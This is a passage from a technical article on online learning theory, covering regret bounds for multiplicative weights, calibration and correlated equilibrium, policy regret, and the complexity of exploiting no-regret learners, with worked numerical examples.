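| 1 | H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | T | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | H | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | T | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

The learner makes about 1.3 mistakes in expectation over these four rounds. After that, "switch" gets a growing share of the total weight, so mistakes become rare.

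To bound the regret, we follow the total weight, which starts at N. Let pₜ be the share of the weight that lies on wrong forecasters in round t. This is also the learner's chance of a mistake. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − pₜ + pₜe^(−η), and by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma this factor is at most e^(−ηpₜ + η²/8). If M is the sum of the pₜ, the learner's expected number of mistakes, the total weight after T rounds is at most

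N · e^(−ηM + η²T/8).

A forecaster that made L mistakes still has a weight of e^(−ηL), which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The last two terms are smallest in total when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

M − L ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

Total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Total regret grows even more slowly with the number of forecasters.

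This guarantee covers the whole game, so the learner can still do badly for a long part of it. Suppose the opponent alternates for 5,000 rounds and then shows heads for 5,000 more. By then, "always heads" has made 2,500 mistakes in the alternating rounds and has almost no weight left. The learner keeps following "switch" and loses nearly all of the next 2,500 or so rounds, until the two forecasters' weights are equal again. Its regret over the whole game is still close to zero, because "always heads" also made about 2,500 mistakes. Hazan and Koren use a version that adds a small share of the total weight to every forecaster after each round, so no weight gets too close to zero. With three forecasters, their bound limits the regret to about 620 mistakes in any stretch of up to 5,000 rounds.

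### A 100-bit seed and 10,000 rounds

Suppose the opponent computes 10,000 moves of matching pennies from a 100-bit seed, using a generator that is secure against the learner's computer. The learner knows the program and could put one forecaster on its list for every possible seed. One of the 2¹⁰⁰ forecasters never makes a mistake, so L = 0, and the learner expects at most

√(5,000 × 100 × ln 2) ≈ 589

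mistakes, compared with 5,000 from guessing. A matcher with this record would win at least 8,822 units on average.

No computer can run this learner, because it has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ weights to update each round, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion updates per second. A matcher with unlimited time who plays the majority move among the fitting seeds, as in the second section, makes at most 50 mistakes on average. The bound of 589 is higher because it also covers lists on which no forecaster is perfect.

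A real learner has to make do with efficient forecasters. With 1,024 of them, the bound on its regret is √(5,000 × ln 1,024), or about 186 mistakes. But a learner that runs 1,024 efficient programs and updates their weights is itself an efficient program. If the generator is secure, it makes a mistake about half the time, just as each of its forecasters does. The table compares several lists over the 10,000 rounds:

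| Forecasters on the list | Bound on regret | Expected mistakes against the generator | Feasible to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads and always tails | 59 | about 5,000 | Yes |
| 1,024 efficient forecasters | 186 | about 5,000 | Yes |
| 1,048,576 efficient forecasters | 263 | about 5,000 | Yes |
| All 2¹⁰⁰ seeds | 589 | at most 589 | No |

The learner with the highest regret bound makes by far the fewest mistakes. Low regret guarantees only that no forecaster on the list did much better than the learner.

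Each forecaster's total typically differs from 5,000 by about 50 mistakes, so some will seem better by luck. If the 1,024 forecasters err independently, the best of them makes about 4,840 mistakes, and the learner's regret is about 160 although no forecaster has any skill. Anyone who followed the best forecaster for another 10,000 rounds would again be wrong half the time. Every learner expects 5,000 mistakes against real coin flips, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below 160 for such a list, and the bound of 186 can't be improved much.

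A learner can also have low regret and make 5,000 mistakes against an opponent who is easy to forecast. This happens with the 20-bit shift register from the second section whenever no forecaster on the learner's list exploits the linear rule behind the moves. A forecaster that runs the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm makes about 20 mistakes in the first 40 rounds and none afterwards. Adding it to the list reduces the learner's expected total to at most about 206 mistakes. Regret measured against the original list could not have shown that this improvement was possible.

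Low regret still limits the learner's losses. On any sequence, either "always heads" or "always tails" is right at least half the time. A learner with both on its list of 1,024 forecasters therefore expects at most 5,186 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, for an expected loss of at most 372 units. A learner that flipped a coin in every round would be guaranteed to break even on average, but it could never profit from a pattern. The low-regret learner risks a small loss but can exploit any pattern that one of its forecasters detects. Lengthening the list from a thousand forecasters to a million raises the regret bound only from 186 to 263. The main drawback is computing time, which grows in proportion to the length of the list.

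### Can a learner avoid running every forecaster?

Hazan and Koren asked how much time a learner could save with an optimisation oracle, a routine that takes any weighted record of past moves and returns, in a single step, the forecaster with the fewest mistakes on it. Such an oracle helps greatly when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because the learner then needs only on the order of log N examples to choose among N forecasters, and the one the oracle picks will probably do well in future.

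When an opponent chooses the sequence, a learner who follows the forecaster with the best record can be wrong in every round. Suppose one forecaster always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and the opponent alternates, starting with heads. After an odd number of rounds, the heads forecaster is ahead, so the learner predicts heads and the opponent plays tails. After an even number, the forecasters are tied, and if the learner breaks ties in favour of tails, it predicts tails and the opponent plays heads. Each forecaster, by contrast, is wrong in only half the rounds.

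Hazan and Koren construct an algorithm that avoids this problem and runs in about √N total time, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target regret. It concentrates on the leaders, the forecasters that had the best record at some point in the game. If there are few leaders, the learner can keep weights for only them. If there are many, it also draws about √N forecasters at random, and one of these is probably among the last √N leaders. The learner competes with that forecaster until the forecaster takes the lead, after which at most about √N leaders remain.

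For 2¹⁰⁰ forecasters, √N is about 10¹⁵, while N is about 10³⁰. But the algorithm saves time by doing little work in each round, so it needs many more rounds. With the constants in Hazan and Koren's bound, an average regret of 0.1 for this many forecasters takes about 3 × 10²⁴ rounds, so the bound is useless over 10,000 rounds.

Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Even with the oracle, a learner needs a total time of about √N to guarantee an average regret below a fixed constant. Their proof uses a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Each of N points has a height, there is a single peak, and the searcher must find out whether the peak's height is even or odd. A searcher who can look up the height of any point, and so climb from neighbour to neighbour, still needs about √N steps in the hardest cases. Hazan and Koren turn this problem into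 a game in which each call to the oracle helps the learner no more than one step uphill would.

The lower bound applies to arbitrary lists and sequences, which can be harder than a list of seeds. If the opponent uses a 100-bit seed, one oracle call after slightly more than 100 rounds would typically return the right seed, and the learner would make no more mistakes. But that call amounts to breaking the generator. A learner may therefore struggle to find the forecaster that best fits the past and, as a separate problem, may be misled when the best forecaster keeps changing.

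One kind of learning can also be harder than the other without an oracle. Hazan and Koren cite a 1990 result by Avrim Blum. He showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient learner can learn a certain class of rules from independent examples, but no efficient learner can learn it when an opponent chooses the examples and their order.

### Systems with a hidden state

Forecasters often deal with a dynamical system, in which a hidden state changes according to a fixed rule and the forecaster sees only a measurement of it. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Dogariu, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for predicting the next measurement. The algorithm aims to predict nearly as well as the best of a large class of linear predictors, without reconstructing the state. For a broad range of systems, its total squared error over T steps grows only like a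 power of log T. The bound also depends on Q★, which measures how complicated a linear predictor must be to track the system.

A player with a seed is such a system. Its state consists of the fixed seed and a counter that goes up by one each round until the sequence restarts. Dogariu and colleagues use this example to show that some dependence on the system is unavoidable. Heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, and the forecaster states a number a between −1 and 1. If the move is y, the forecaster loses |a − y|, which equals 1 − ay. A forecaster who always answers 0 loses 1 per round, and one who always answers +1 or −1 and is right half the time loses the same on average. Dogariu and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, no efficient forecaster can bring its expected loss noticeably below 1 in any round before the sequence repeats.

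The proof turns a successful forecaster into a test for the generator, as in Yao's theorem from the first section. Because this forecaster outputs a number instead of a definite guess, the test outputs yes with probability (1 + ay)/2.

Dogariu and colleagues' own algorithm is efficient, so this limit applies to it too. Its guarantee remains true because Q★ can be so large that the error bound is useless until the sequence repeats. They add that, once the forecaster has seen a full cycle, it can search all the seeds for one that fits and then predict every later move. But by then it could replay the stored moves instead. The search helps a forecaster with unlimited computation much earlier, as the first section explained.

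### Learning a rule about data that nobody can forecast

An observer may not need to forecast the data an agent receives to predict its decisions. Suppose an automated seller receives an offer between 0 and 1 each round and accepts it if it meets a secret reserve price. The offers come from a secure generator, so no efficient observer can forecast the next one. But the observer sees each offer before guessing whether the seller will accept it.

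The seller's answers are still easy to learn. After n offers, the answer is uncertain only for offers between the highest rejected and the lowest accepted. A new offer falls into this gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1) on average. Even an observer who guessed wrong on every offer in the gap would make fewer than 20 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds.

*Learning with Simulators*, by Voitovych and colleagues, extends this idea to a much wider range of processes and rules. In each round a process produces an item, such as an offer, and the learner guesses its label, such as accepted or rejected. The learner has to learn the rule that assigns labels to items, but it never has to forecast the items. In matching pennies, however, the learner has to forecast the opponent's next move without seeing an item first.

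The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of possible rules. This is the largest number d for which rules in the class can label some set of d items in all 2ᵈ possible ways. Reserve prices have VC dimension 1, because a seller with a reserve price might accept or reject any single offer but cannot accept 0.3 and reject 0.6. The class of rules for accepting offers between a lower and an upper limit has VC dimension 2. If the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the learnable classes are exactly those with finite VC dimension.

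If an opponent can choose the offers freely, it becomes impossible to learn even a seller's reserve price. The opponent first offers 0.5. If the seller accepts, the reserve price is at most 0.5 and the next offer is 0.25. If the seller rejects, the next offer is 0.75. Each later offer is the midpoint of the remaining range, so the earlier answers don't help the learner predict the next one. The opponent can fix the offers and answers in advance by flipping a coin for each binary digit of the reserve price, and the learner is then wrong half the time.

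Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, explain that the Littlestone dimension is what matters against an unrestricted opponent. It is the largest number of successive questions an opponent can plan, each depending on the answers so far, such that every possible series of answers fits some rule in the class. It is infinite for reserve prices. They study opponents who can only draw each item from a restricted set of distributions. The opponent's halving strategy fails if none of these distributions can place a noticeable probability on ever smaller ranges of prices.

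Voitovych and colleagues restrict the opponent's computing time instead. They construct a single algorithm that learns any class of VC dimension d under every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time. The items may depend on each other in any way, and the learner does not know the process. Its average regret per round tends to zero. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Build a universal simulator, a time-limited mixture of programs like the one in the third section. Its output is a random sequence of items.
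2. Draw many sequences from the simulator and take one item at random from each.
3. List every labelling of these items that a rule in the class can produce. For each labelling, construct a candidate rule that applies to all items, by fitting rules to three parts of the sample and taking a majority vote.
4. Play the real game with multiplicative weights, using the candidate rules as forecasters.

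Finite VC dimension keeps the list of candidates short. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of rules with dimension d can label n items in at most (en/d)ᵈ ways when n is at least d. For example, reserve-price rules can label 10,000 different offers in only 10,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ways.

One candidate comes from the labels the true rule would give, and it is rarely wrong on the simulator's items. If the shortest program that samples the real process within the time limit has K bits, the simulator gives every sequence at least about 2⁻ᴷ/K² times its real probability. The candidate's error rate on the real process is therefore at most about K²·2ᴷ times its error rate on the simulator.

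### What the guarantee requires

The labelling rule must be fixed before the process produces any items. A seller who raises the reserve price after an observer guesses it correctly violates this condition. The true rule must also belong to the class the learner is using, an assumption called realisability. Voitovych and colleagues prove that their learner needs this assumption. For reserve prices, if the true rule is outside the class, any learner that draws only finitely many sequences from the simulator can have regret proportional to T.

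The algorithm also needs a routine that finds a rule in the class to fit a given set of labelled items, or reports that none exists. Each use of this routine counts as one step in the theorem, but the running time is still polynomial in Tᵈ and therefore exponential in the dimension d. With 10,000 rounds and d = 10, Tᵈ is 10⁴⁰. Voitovych and colleagues build on Hazan and Koren's lower bound to show that for some classes every learner of this kind needs time exponential in d, even if the simulator matches the process exactly.

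The regret is on the order of

d log T + d·K²·2ᴷ.

The second term does not grow with T, so the average regret approaches zero as T increases, but this can take extremely long. For a process whose program has only 20 bits, K²·2ᴷ is about 400 million. An algorithm that runs in time exponential in T could lower the regret to the order of d log T + dK, so the factor 2ᴷ arises because this learner runs in polynomial time.

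The theorem does not help against the opponent with the 100-bit seed. Let the items be the round numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let each label be the opponent's move in that round. The process is then trivial, but the class contains a rule for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and its VC dimension may be as high as 100. Tᵈ could then reach 10⁴⁰⁰, far more than the number of seeds. The routine that finds a fitting rule would also have to recover the seed from the moves, which is as hard as breaking the generator.

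Alternatively, the seed can be part of the process. Suppose a generator with a 100-bit seed supplies the 10,000 binary digits of the reserve price, and the offers follow a binary search for that price. Each of the seller's answers then reveals one bit of the generator's output, so an efficient learner mispredicts about half of them. The price must be fixed in advance, so the program that produces the offers has to contain the seed. K is therefore at least about 100, and the bound on regret is above 10³⁴.

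### Why the learner cannot simulate the future

The algorithm draws complete sequences from the simulator and never asks how the sequence it has actually seen might continue. If it could draw such continuations, which Voitovych and colleagues call conditional simulation, it would do much better. They give another algorithm for this case whose running time is polynomial in T, with no d in the exponent. It needs a stronger routine, one that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes even if none fits perfectly, but the true rule no longer has to belong to the class. Its regret is on the order of

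√(dT(1 + D)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real process and the simulator, summed over all rounds. For the universal simulator, D is at most about K + 2 log₂ K bits. The length of the program then appears under a square root and no longer as an exponent.

If one-way functions exist, no efficient routine can draw continuations from the universal simulator. Suppose one could, and we gave it the moves of an opponent that uses a secure generator. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the opponent's program and seed, the surprise argument from the third section limits the simulator's total extra surprise to about 1,000 bits. In a game of 100,000 rounds, the continuations would therefore match the opponent's next move most of the time. The routine would then be efficiently forecasting a secure generator, which is impossible.

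Conditional simulation is feasible for some processes with a simpler structure. In a linear dynamical system with random noise, each new state is a fixed matrix times the old state, plus noise. A learner that observes the states but isn't given the matrix can draw matrices that fit the record and simulate the system forward with each. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this makes average regret tend to zero for every class of finite VC dimension, as long as the system doesn't tend to grow exponentially. The guarantee holds even if the record does not determine the matrix accurately, because the learner only needs to predict which items are likely to come up and how the rules in the class would label them.

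## What changes when the opponent reacts to the forecast or to the play?

In most games, unlike those in the previous section, the opponent's moves depend on the learner's play. The regret bound for multiplicative weights still holds if the opponent reacts to earlier rounds, but regret is much less meaningful, because the opponent would have reacted differently to other moves. An opponent who can see or compute a forecast can act to make it wrong, and one who remembers earlier moves can reward or punish them.

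### A rule that defeats every deterministic forecaster

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads before each round, and the opponent shows heads if this probability is below one half and tails otherwise. Every forecast then misses the outcome by at least 0.5, even though the opponent's rule is public and trivial to compute. An opponent with a copy of a deterministic forecaster's program can do this without hearing the forecast. The Simplified Adversarial Offer from the fourth section punishes a deterministic agent's choice in the same way.

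A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 40%, but a long record can. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the rounds for which it forecast heads with probability p, heads came up in a fraction p. If the forecaster announced p in Nₚ of T rounds, and a fraction rₚ of those rounds were heads, its calibration error is

Σₚ (Nₚ/T) · |rₚ − p|.

Against the opponent just described, this error is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts.

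Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability expects to be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, replied that no such forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast p, and no forecast equals the chance that results from it. The chance is p + 1/2 if p is at most 1/2, and 1 − p otherwise, so a forecast of 40% makes the chance of rain 90%, and a forecast of 70% makes it 30%.

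Both rules jump at one half. If the opponent's reaction were continuous in the forecast, some forecast would be self-fulfilling. For example, if the opponent showed heads with probability 1 − p after a forecast of p, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

### Restoring calibration with random forecasts

Foster and Vohra show in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any opponent by drawing its forecasts at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the probability of each forecast, but it has to move before it sees which forecast the forecaster drew.

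Their method uses a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and charges each forecast a penalty equal to its squared error. For every pair of forecasts i and j, the forecaster tracks Rᵢⱼ, the amount it would have saved by announcing j whenever it announced i (or zero if it would have saved nothing). It then chooses the probabilities wᵢ for the next round so that, for every i,

wᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼᵢ.

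In a simple example, the forecaster can announce only 40% or 60%. Announcing 60% every time it announced 40% would have reduced its total loss by 3 units, and the reverse switch would have reduced it by 1 unit. These reductions are its two regrets. It now announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 60% with probability 3/4, since 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. Whatever the opponent does next, the expected changes in the two regrets, each multiplied by that regret's current size, add up to zero. The sum of the squared regrets therefore grows by at most a fixed amount per round, so each regret grows no faster than √T over T rounds.

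This is enough for calibration. Suppose heads came up in 70% of the rounds with a forecast of 40%. Forecasting 70% in those rounds instead would have reduced the penalty by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 per round. The possible savings per round shrink to zero, so such a mismatch cannot last, apart from a small error due to the gaps in the list.

The forecaster needs new random bits every round, but if one-way functions exist, it can use pseudorandom bits computed from a short secret seed and stay calibrated against every efficient opponent.

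Calibration is useful for decisions. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an event planner who earns \$100 from a picnic on a dry day, loses \$900 if it rains and gets nothing for cancelling. The picnic is worth holding if the chance of rain is below 10%. If the planner follows calibrated forecasts each day, their average regret against always holding the picnic or always cancelling tends to zero.

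But a calibrated forecaster may know very little. If an opponent alternates heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and so is a forecast that names every move correctly. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* therefore recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. This is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much the outcomes vary among rounds with the same forecast. Both forecasts have a calibration score of 0, but the constant forecast has a refinement score of 0.25 and the perfect forecast has a refinement score of 0.

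### Correlated equilibrium

If both players forecast each other and both forecasts are calibrated, their play settles into a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of moves from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two recommendations are independent.

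Foster and Vohra illustrate this with a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability and earn 1/3 each on average. A mediator can raise both players' earnings by drawing one of the six cells in which somebody wins, each with probability 1/6, and recommending to each player their part of it. A row player who is told to play row 1 knows that the other player has been told to play column 1 or column 2, with equal probability. Playing row 1 then earns 1/2 on average, row 2 would earn the same, and row 3 would earn nothing. The other cases are similar, so following the recommendations is an equilibrium, and each player earns 1/2 on average.

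Foster and Vohra prove that players can approach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If each player's forecasts are calibrated and each plays a best response to its own forecast, the frequencies of the pairs of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In every round where the row player chose row 1, row 1 was a best response to the forecast. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the column player's actual frequencies in these rounds are an average of the forecasts. A move that is a best response to several forecasts is also a best response to their average, so the row player would not have gained by replacing row 1 with any other single move in those rounds, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

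The proof assumes that each player breaks ties the same way in every round. Suppose instead that both players in matching pennies forecast a 50% chance of heads every round, and both break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both forecasts are calibrated, yet the matcher wins every round.

Calibration doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, every correlated equilibrium can be reached with some pair of calibrated forecasting methods. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, shows that players can also reach correlated equilibrium without forecasting each other, by following a rule based on regrets.

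### The cost of calibration with many outcomes

Forecasts of an opponent with two moves can be calibrated in relatively few rounds. Classical methods keep the total calibration error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so an average error of 0.1 takes on the order of a thousand rounds. Fishelson and Mohri report that the best bound is now on the order of T^0.663. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound on total error from about 10,000 to about 9,500, ignoring constant factors.

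A player who faces ten others with two moves each has to forecast their joint move, which has 1,024 possible values. With d outcomes, a list of forecasts spaced ε apart has on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ entries, and methods that use such a list need exponentially many rounds in d.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, gave evidence that no method of weak calibration can avoid heavy computation altogether. Weak calibration pools rounds with similar forecasts instead of treating each forecast separately. A deterministic forecaster can achieve it even against the opponent who shows heads whenever the forecast is below one half. If the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, the opponent alternates between heads and tails, so the frequency of heads over the pooled rounds matches the average forecast.

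Their proof uses a calibrated forecaster to find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for each pair of moves.
2. Two simulated players each choose a best response to the forecast of the other's move, slightly smoothed so that it does not jump.
3. The forecaster sees the resulting moves and updates its forecast. These steps repeat for many rounds.

A calibrated forecast must match the players' average behaviour, which is a best response to the forecast. In a typical round, the forecast is therefore approximately a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If the forecaster's total running time were polynomial in d and 1/ε, an efficient randomised algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD, the class of problems no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. Computer scientists widely believe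 this is impossible.

The result still allows efficient methods for a fixed accuracy. Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) describes one that takes a number of rounds polynomial in d for any fixed error ε, but exponential in 1/ε. It also proves that reducing the error to 1/d, or to some other inverse polynomial, takes more than polynomially many rounds, even for forecasters with unlimited computing power.

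In October 2026 Fishelson and Mohri reduced the number of rounds to d^(O(1/ε)) with a simple algorithm. After every round, it stores a weighted average of the outcomes so far, with weight 1 for the latest outcome, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5, and so on. It then picks one of the stored averages at random as its next forecast, weighting them in the same way from latest to oldest. If the first three outcomes are heads, tails, heads, the stored averages are 100%, 25% and 78%. The algorithm forecasts heads at 78% with probability 0.65, at 25% with probability 0.22 and at 100% with probability 0.13.

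If we ignore the constant in the exponent, calibrating forecasts over ten outcomes to an error of 0.1 takes 10¹⁰ rounds, compared with more than 10¹⁰⁰ by Peng's bound. Even the new bound is of little use for a game of realistic length. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists finding an efficient and meaningful notion of calibration with many outcomes as an open problem.

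### Exposing a forecaster who knows nothing

A forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent can still be calibrated, so calibration does not show whether a forecaster has such knowledge. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the same is true of any test that is decided after a fixed number of rounds and almost always passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomised forecaster passes with the same high probability on every sequence, without knowing how the sequence is generated.

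*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that the ignorant forecaster may need unrealistic computing power. Its factoring test treats the opponent's moves as binary digits encoding a number m, followed by what may be its prime factors. The forecaster fails only if the factors are right and, after seeing m, it gave their digits a probability below some small ε.

A forecaster who announces the true probabilities rarely fails the test, because each m has only one correct continuation, and if its true probability is below ε, it comes up with probability below ε. But an ignorant forecaster has to pass the test on every sequence, including those that end with the correct factors of a very large number m. Anyone who had such a forecaster could factor m by showing it the digits of m and drawing each next digit from its forecast until the list of factors was complete. This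 list contains the correct factors with probability at least ε, so on the order of 1/ε attempts are enough.

An opponent could apply this test by multiplying two secret primes, showing the product as a series of heads and tails, and then showing the primes in the same way. An observer who knew the primes beforehand would pass. An observer who always forecast a 50% chance of heads might be well calibrated, but would fail because, if the primes took up 1,000 binary digits, those forecasts would give them a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

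Fortnow and Vohra give an even harder test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They also show that, for any time limit on forecasters, a somewhat slower test can fail every forecaster within that limit on a single sequence. They build the sequence by taking each forecaster in turn and adding a move to which that forecaster gives a probability of at most one half.

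Passing a calibration test does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the process it predicts. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that, for each calibration test, some polynomial-time forecaster can pass without such knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the same is true for a wider class of tests.

### Policy regret

An opponent can also react to a player's moves, without knowing any forecast. Ordinary regret then gives a misleading picture, because it holds the opponent's moves as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it compares the learner with an impossible player, one who secretly plays different moves while the opponent goes on reacting to the original ones. They propose policy regret instead:

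Policy regret(T) = Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, bₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(a, bₜ(a)),

where bₜ(a) is the move the opponent would have made in round t if the learner had played a from the start.

The two measures give opposite verdicts in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of T + 4. One who always cooperates earns 3T. Over a thousand rounds:

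| Learner | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The defector has no ordinary regret, because against an opponent who cooperated once and then defected 999 times, cooperating would have earned only 3. Its policy regret is 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4. The cooperator's ordinary regret is 2,000, because defecting against 1,000 cooperative moves would have earned 5,000, although no player could have earned that much against tit-for-tat.

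A learner with low regret therefore does badly here. Whenever it cooperates, defecting would have earned at least 1 more against the same move. If its average regret tends to zero, it must defect in nearly every round, so it ends up earning about 1 per round instead of 3.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner has two moves, and the opponent singles out the one that the learner is more likely to play first. If the learner starts with that move, the opponent inflicts the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, it inflicts none. The learner therefore suffers the maximum loss with probability at least one half. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all moves give the same result after the first round. More computing power would not help, because the learner has no evidence about the opponent before its first move.

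The learner can do much better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each move for a block of τ rounds and treat the block's average loss as the result of one round. An opponent with a short memory adjusts to the new move early in the block, so the average mostly reflects its long-run response to that move.

Against tit-for-tat, which has a memory of one round, a learner could use blocks of 100 rounds. A block of cooperation earns an average of 3 per round, or 2.97 if the learner defected in the block before. A block of defection earns an average of 1, or 1.04 after a block of cooperation. Within a single round defection always looks better, but over a block cooperation is clearly better, and the learner discovers this. If R(J) bounds the ordinary regret of the underlying algorithm over J rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, the policy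 regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

If an algorithm's regret over J rounds grows like √J and each block lasts about T^(1/3) rounds, policy regret over T rounds grows only like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

### Exploiting a learner that follows a known rule

A learner that uses multiplicative weights chooses its moves at random, but anyone who knows the algorithm and the history of play can compute its probabilities exactly. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies what an opponent, called the optimiser, can gain from knowing them.

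The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest expected payoff the optimiser could get in one round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy, if the learner then played a best response. Under a mild condition on the game, the optimiser can earn nearly this much per round against any learner whose average regret tends to zero. The optimiser plays this strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other move lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so the learner can make such moves in only a vanishing fraction of rounds.

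Against many common algorithms, the optimiser can earn more. Deng and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it almost never plays a move whose total payoff so far is well behind that of another. Multiplicative weights has this property. In the following version of their example, the optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
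| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to playing bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best response is middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays bottom less often, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

Over 10,000 rounds, however, the optimiser can play top for the first 5,000 and bottom for the rest. The table shows what each column would have earned the learner by then:

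| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 |

A learner who always plays the column with the highest total so far plays left for about 5,050 rounds and right for the other 4,950. The optimiser earns nothing from left and 2 per round from right, for a total of about 9,900. Middle would have been the learner's best response throughout the second half, but it did so poorly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up until the last round. The learner's total is about 0, which is also what the best single column would have earned, so it has no regret even though it responded badly for nearly half the game.

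The mistake shows up in a stricter measure, swap regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every occurrence of each move with another move of its choice. Replacing right with middle would have earned about 4,950 more. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser cannot earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose average swap regret tends to zero. A player who best-responds to calibrated forecasts and breaks ties consistently has this protection, by the same argument that leads to correlated equilibrium.

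Ordinary low regret is enough protection if the learner has only two moves or the game is zero-sum. Suppose a learner plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with two forecasters, "always heads" and "always tails". The previous section bounds its regret at 59 mistakes, so even an opponent who knows the learner's probabilities in every round can win at most about 118 units in total, on average.

### How hard is it to find the best exploitation?

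An optimiser who knows the learner's rule can easily compute the learner's next response, but still has to plan, because each move affects all the learner's later responses. With n moves available in each of T rounds, there are nᵀ possible sequences. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence that earns within cT of the best one against multiplicative weights, for some constant c > 0. Any efficient algorithm therefore loses at least c per round on average in some games, compared with the best sequence. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, into a repeated game.

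In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend this to every deterministic mean-based rule that meets a condition on how quickly it reacts. A rule is deterministic here if the record fixes the learner's probabilities. The problem stays hard even if the optimiser may use mixed strategies while the benchmark is the best sequence of fixed moves. They start from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. In their game, the optimiser must use rounds to "activate" a point before collecting a reward from it, and activating two connected points limits the reward.

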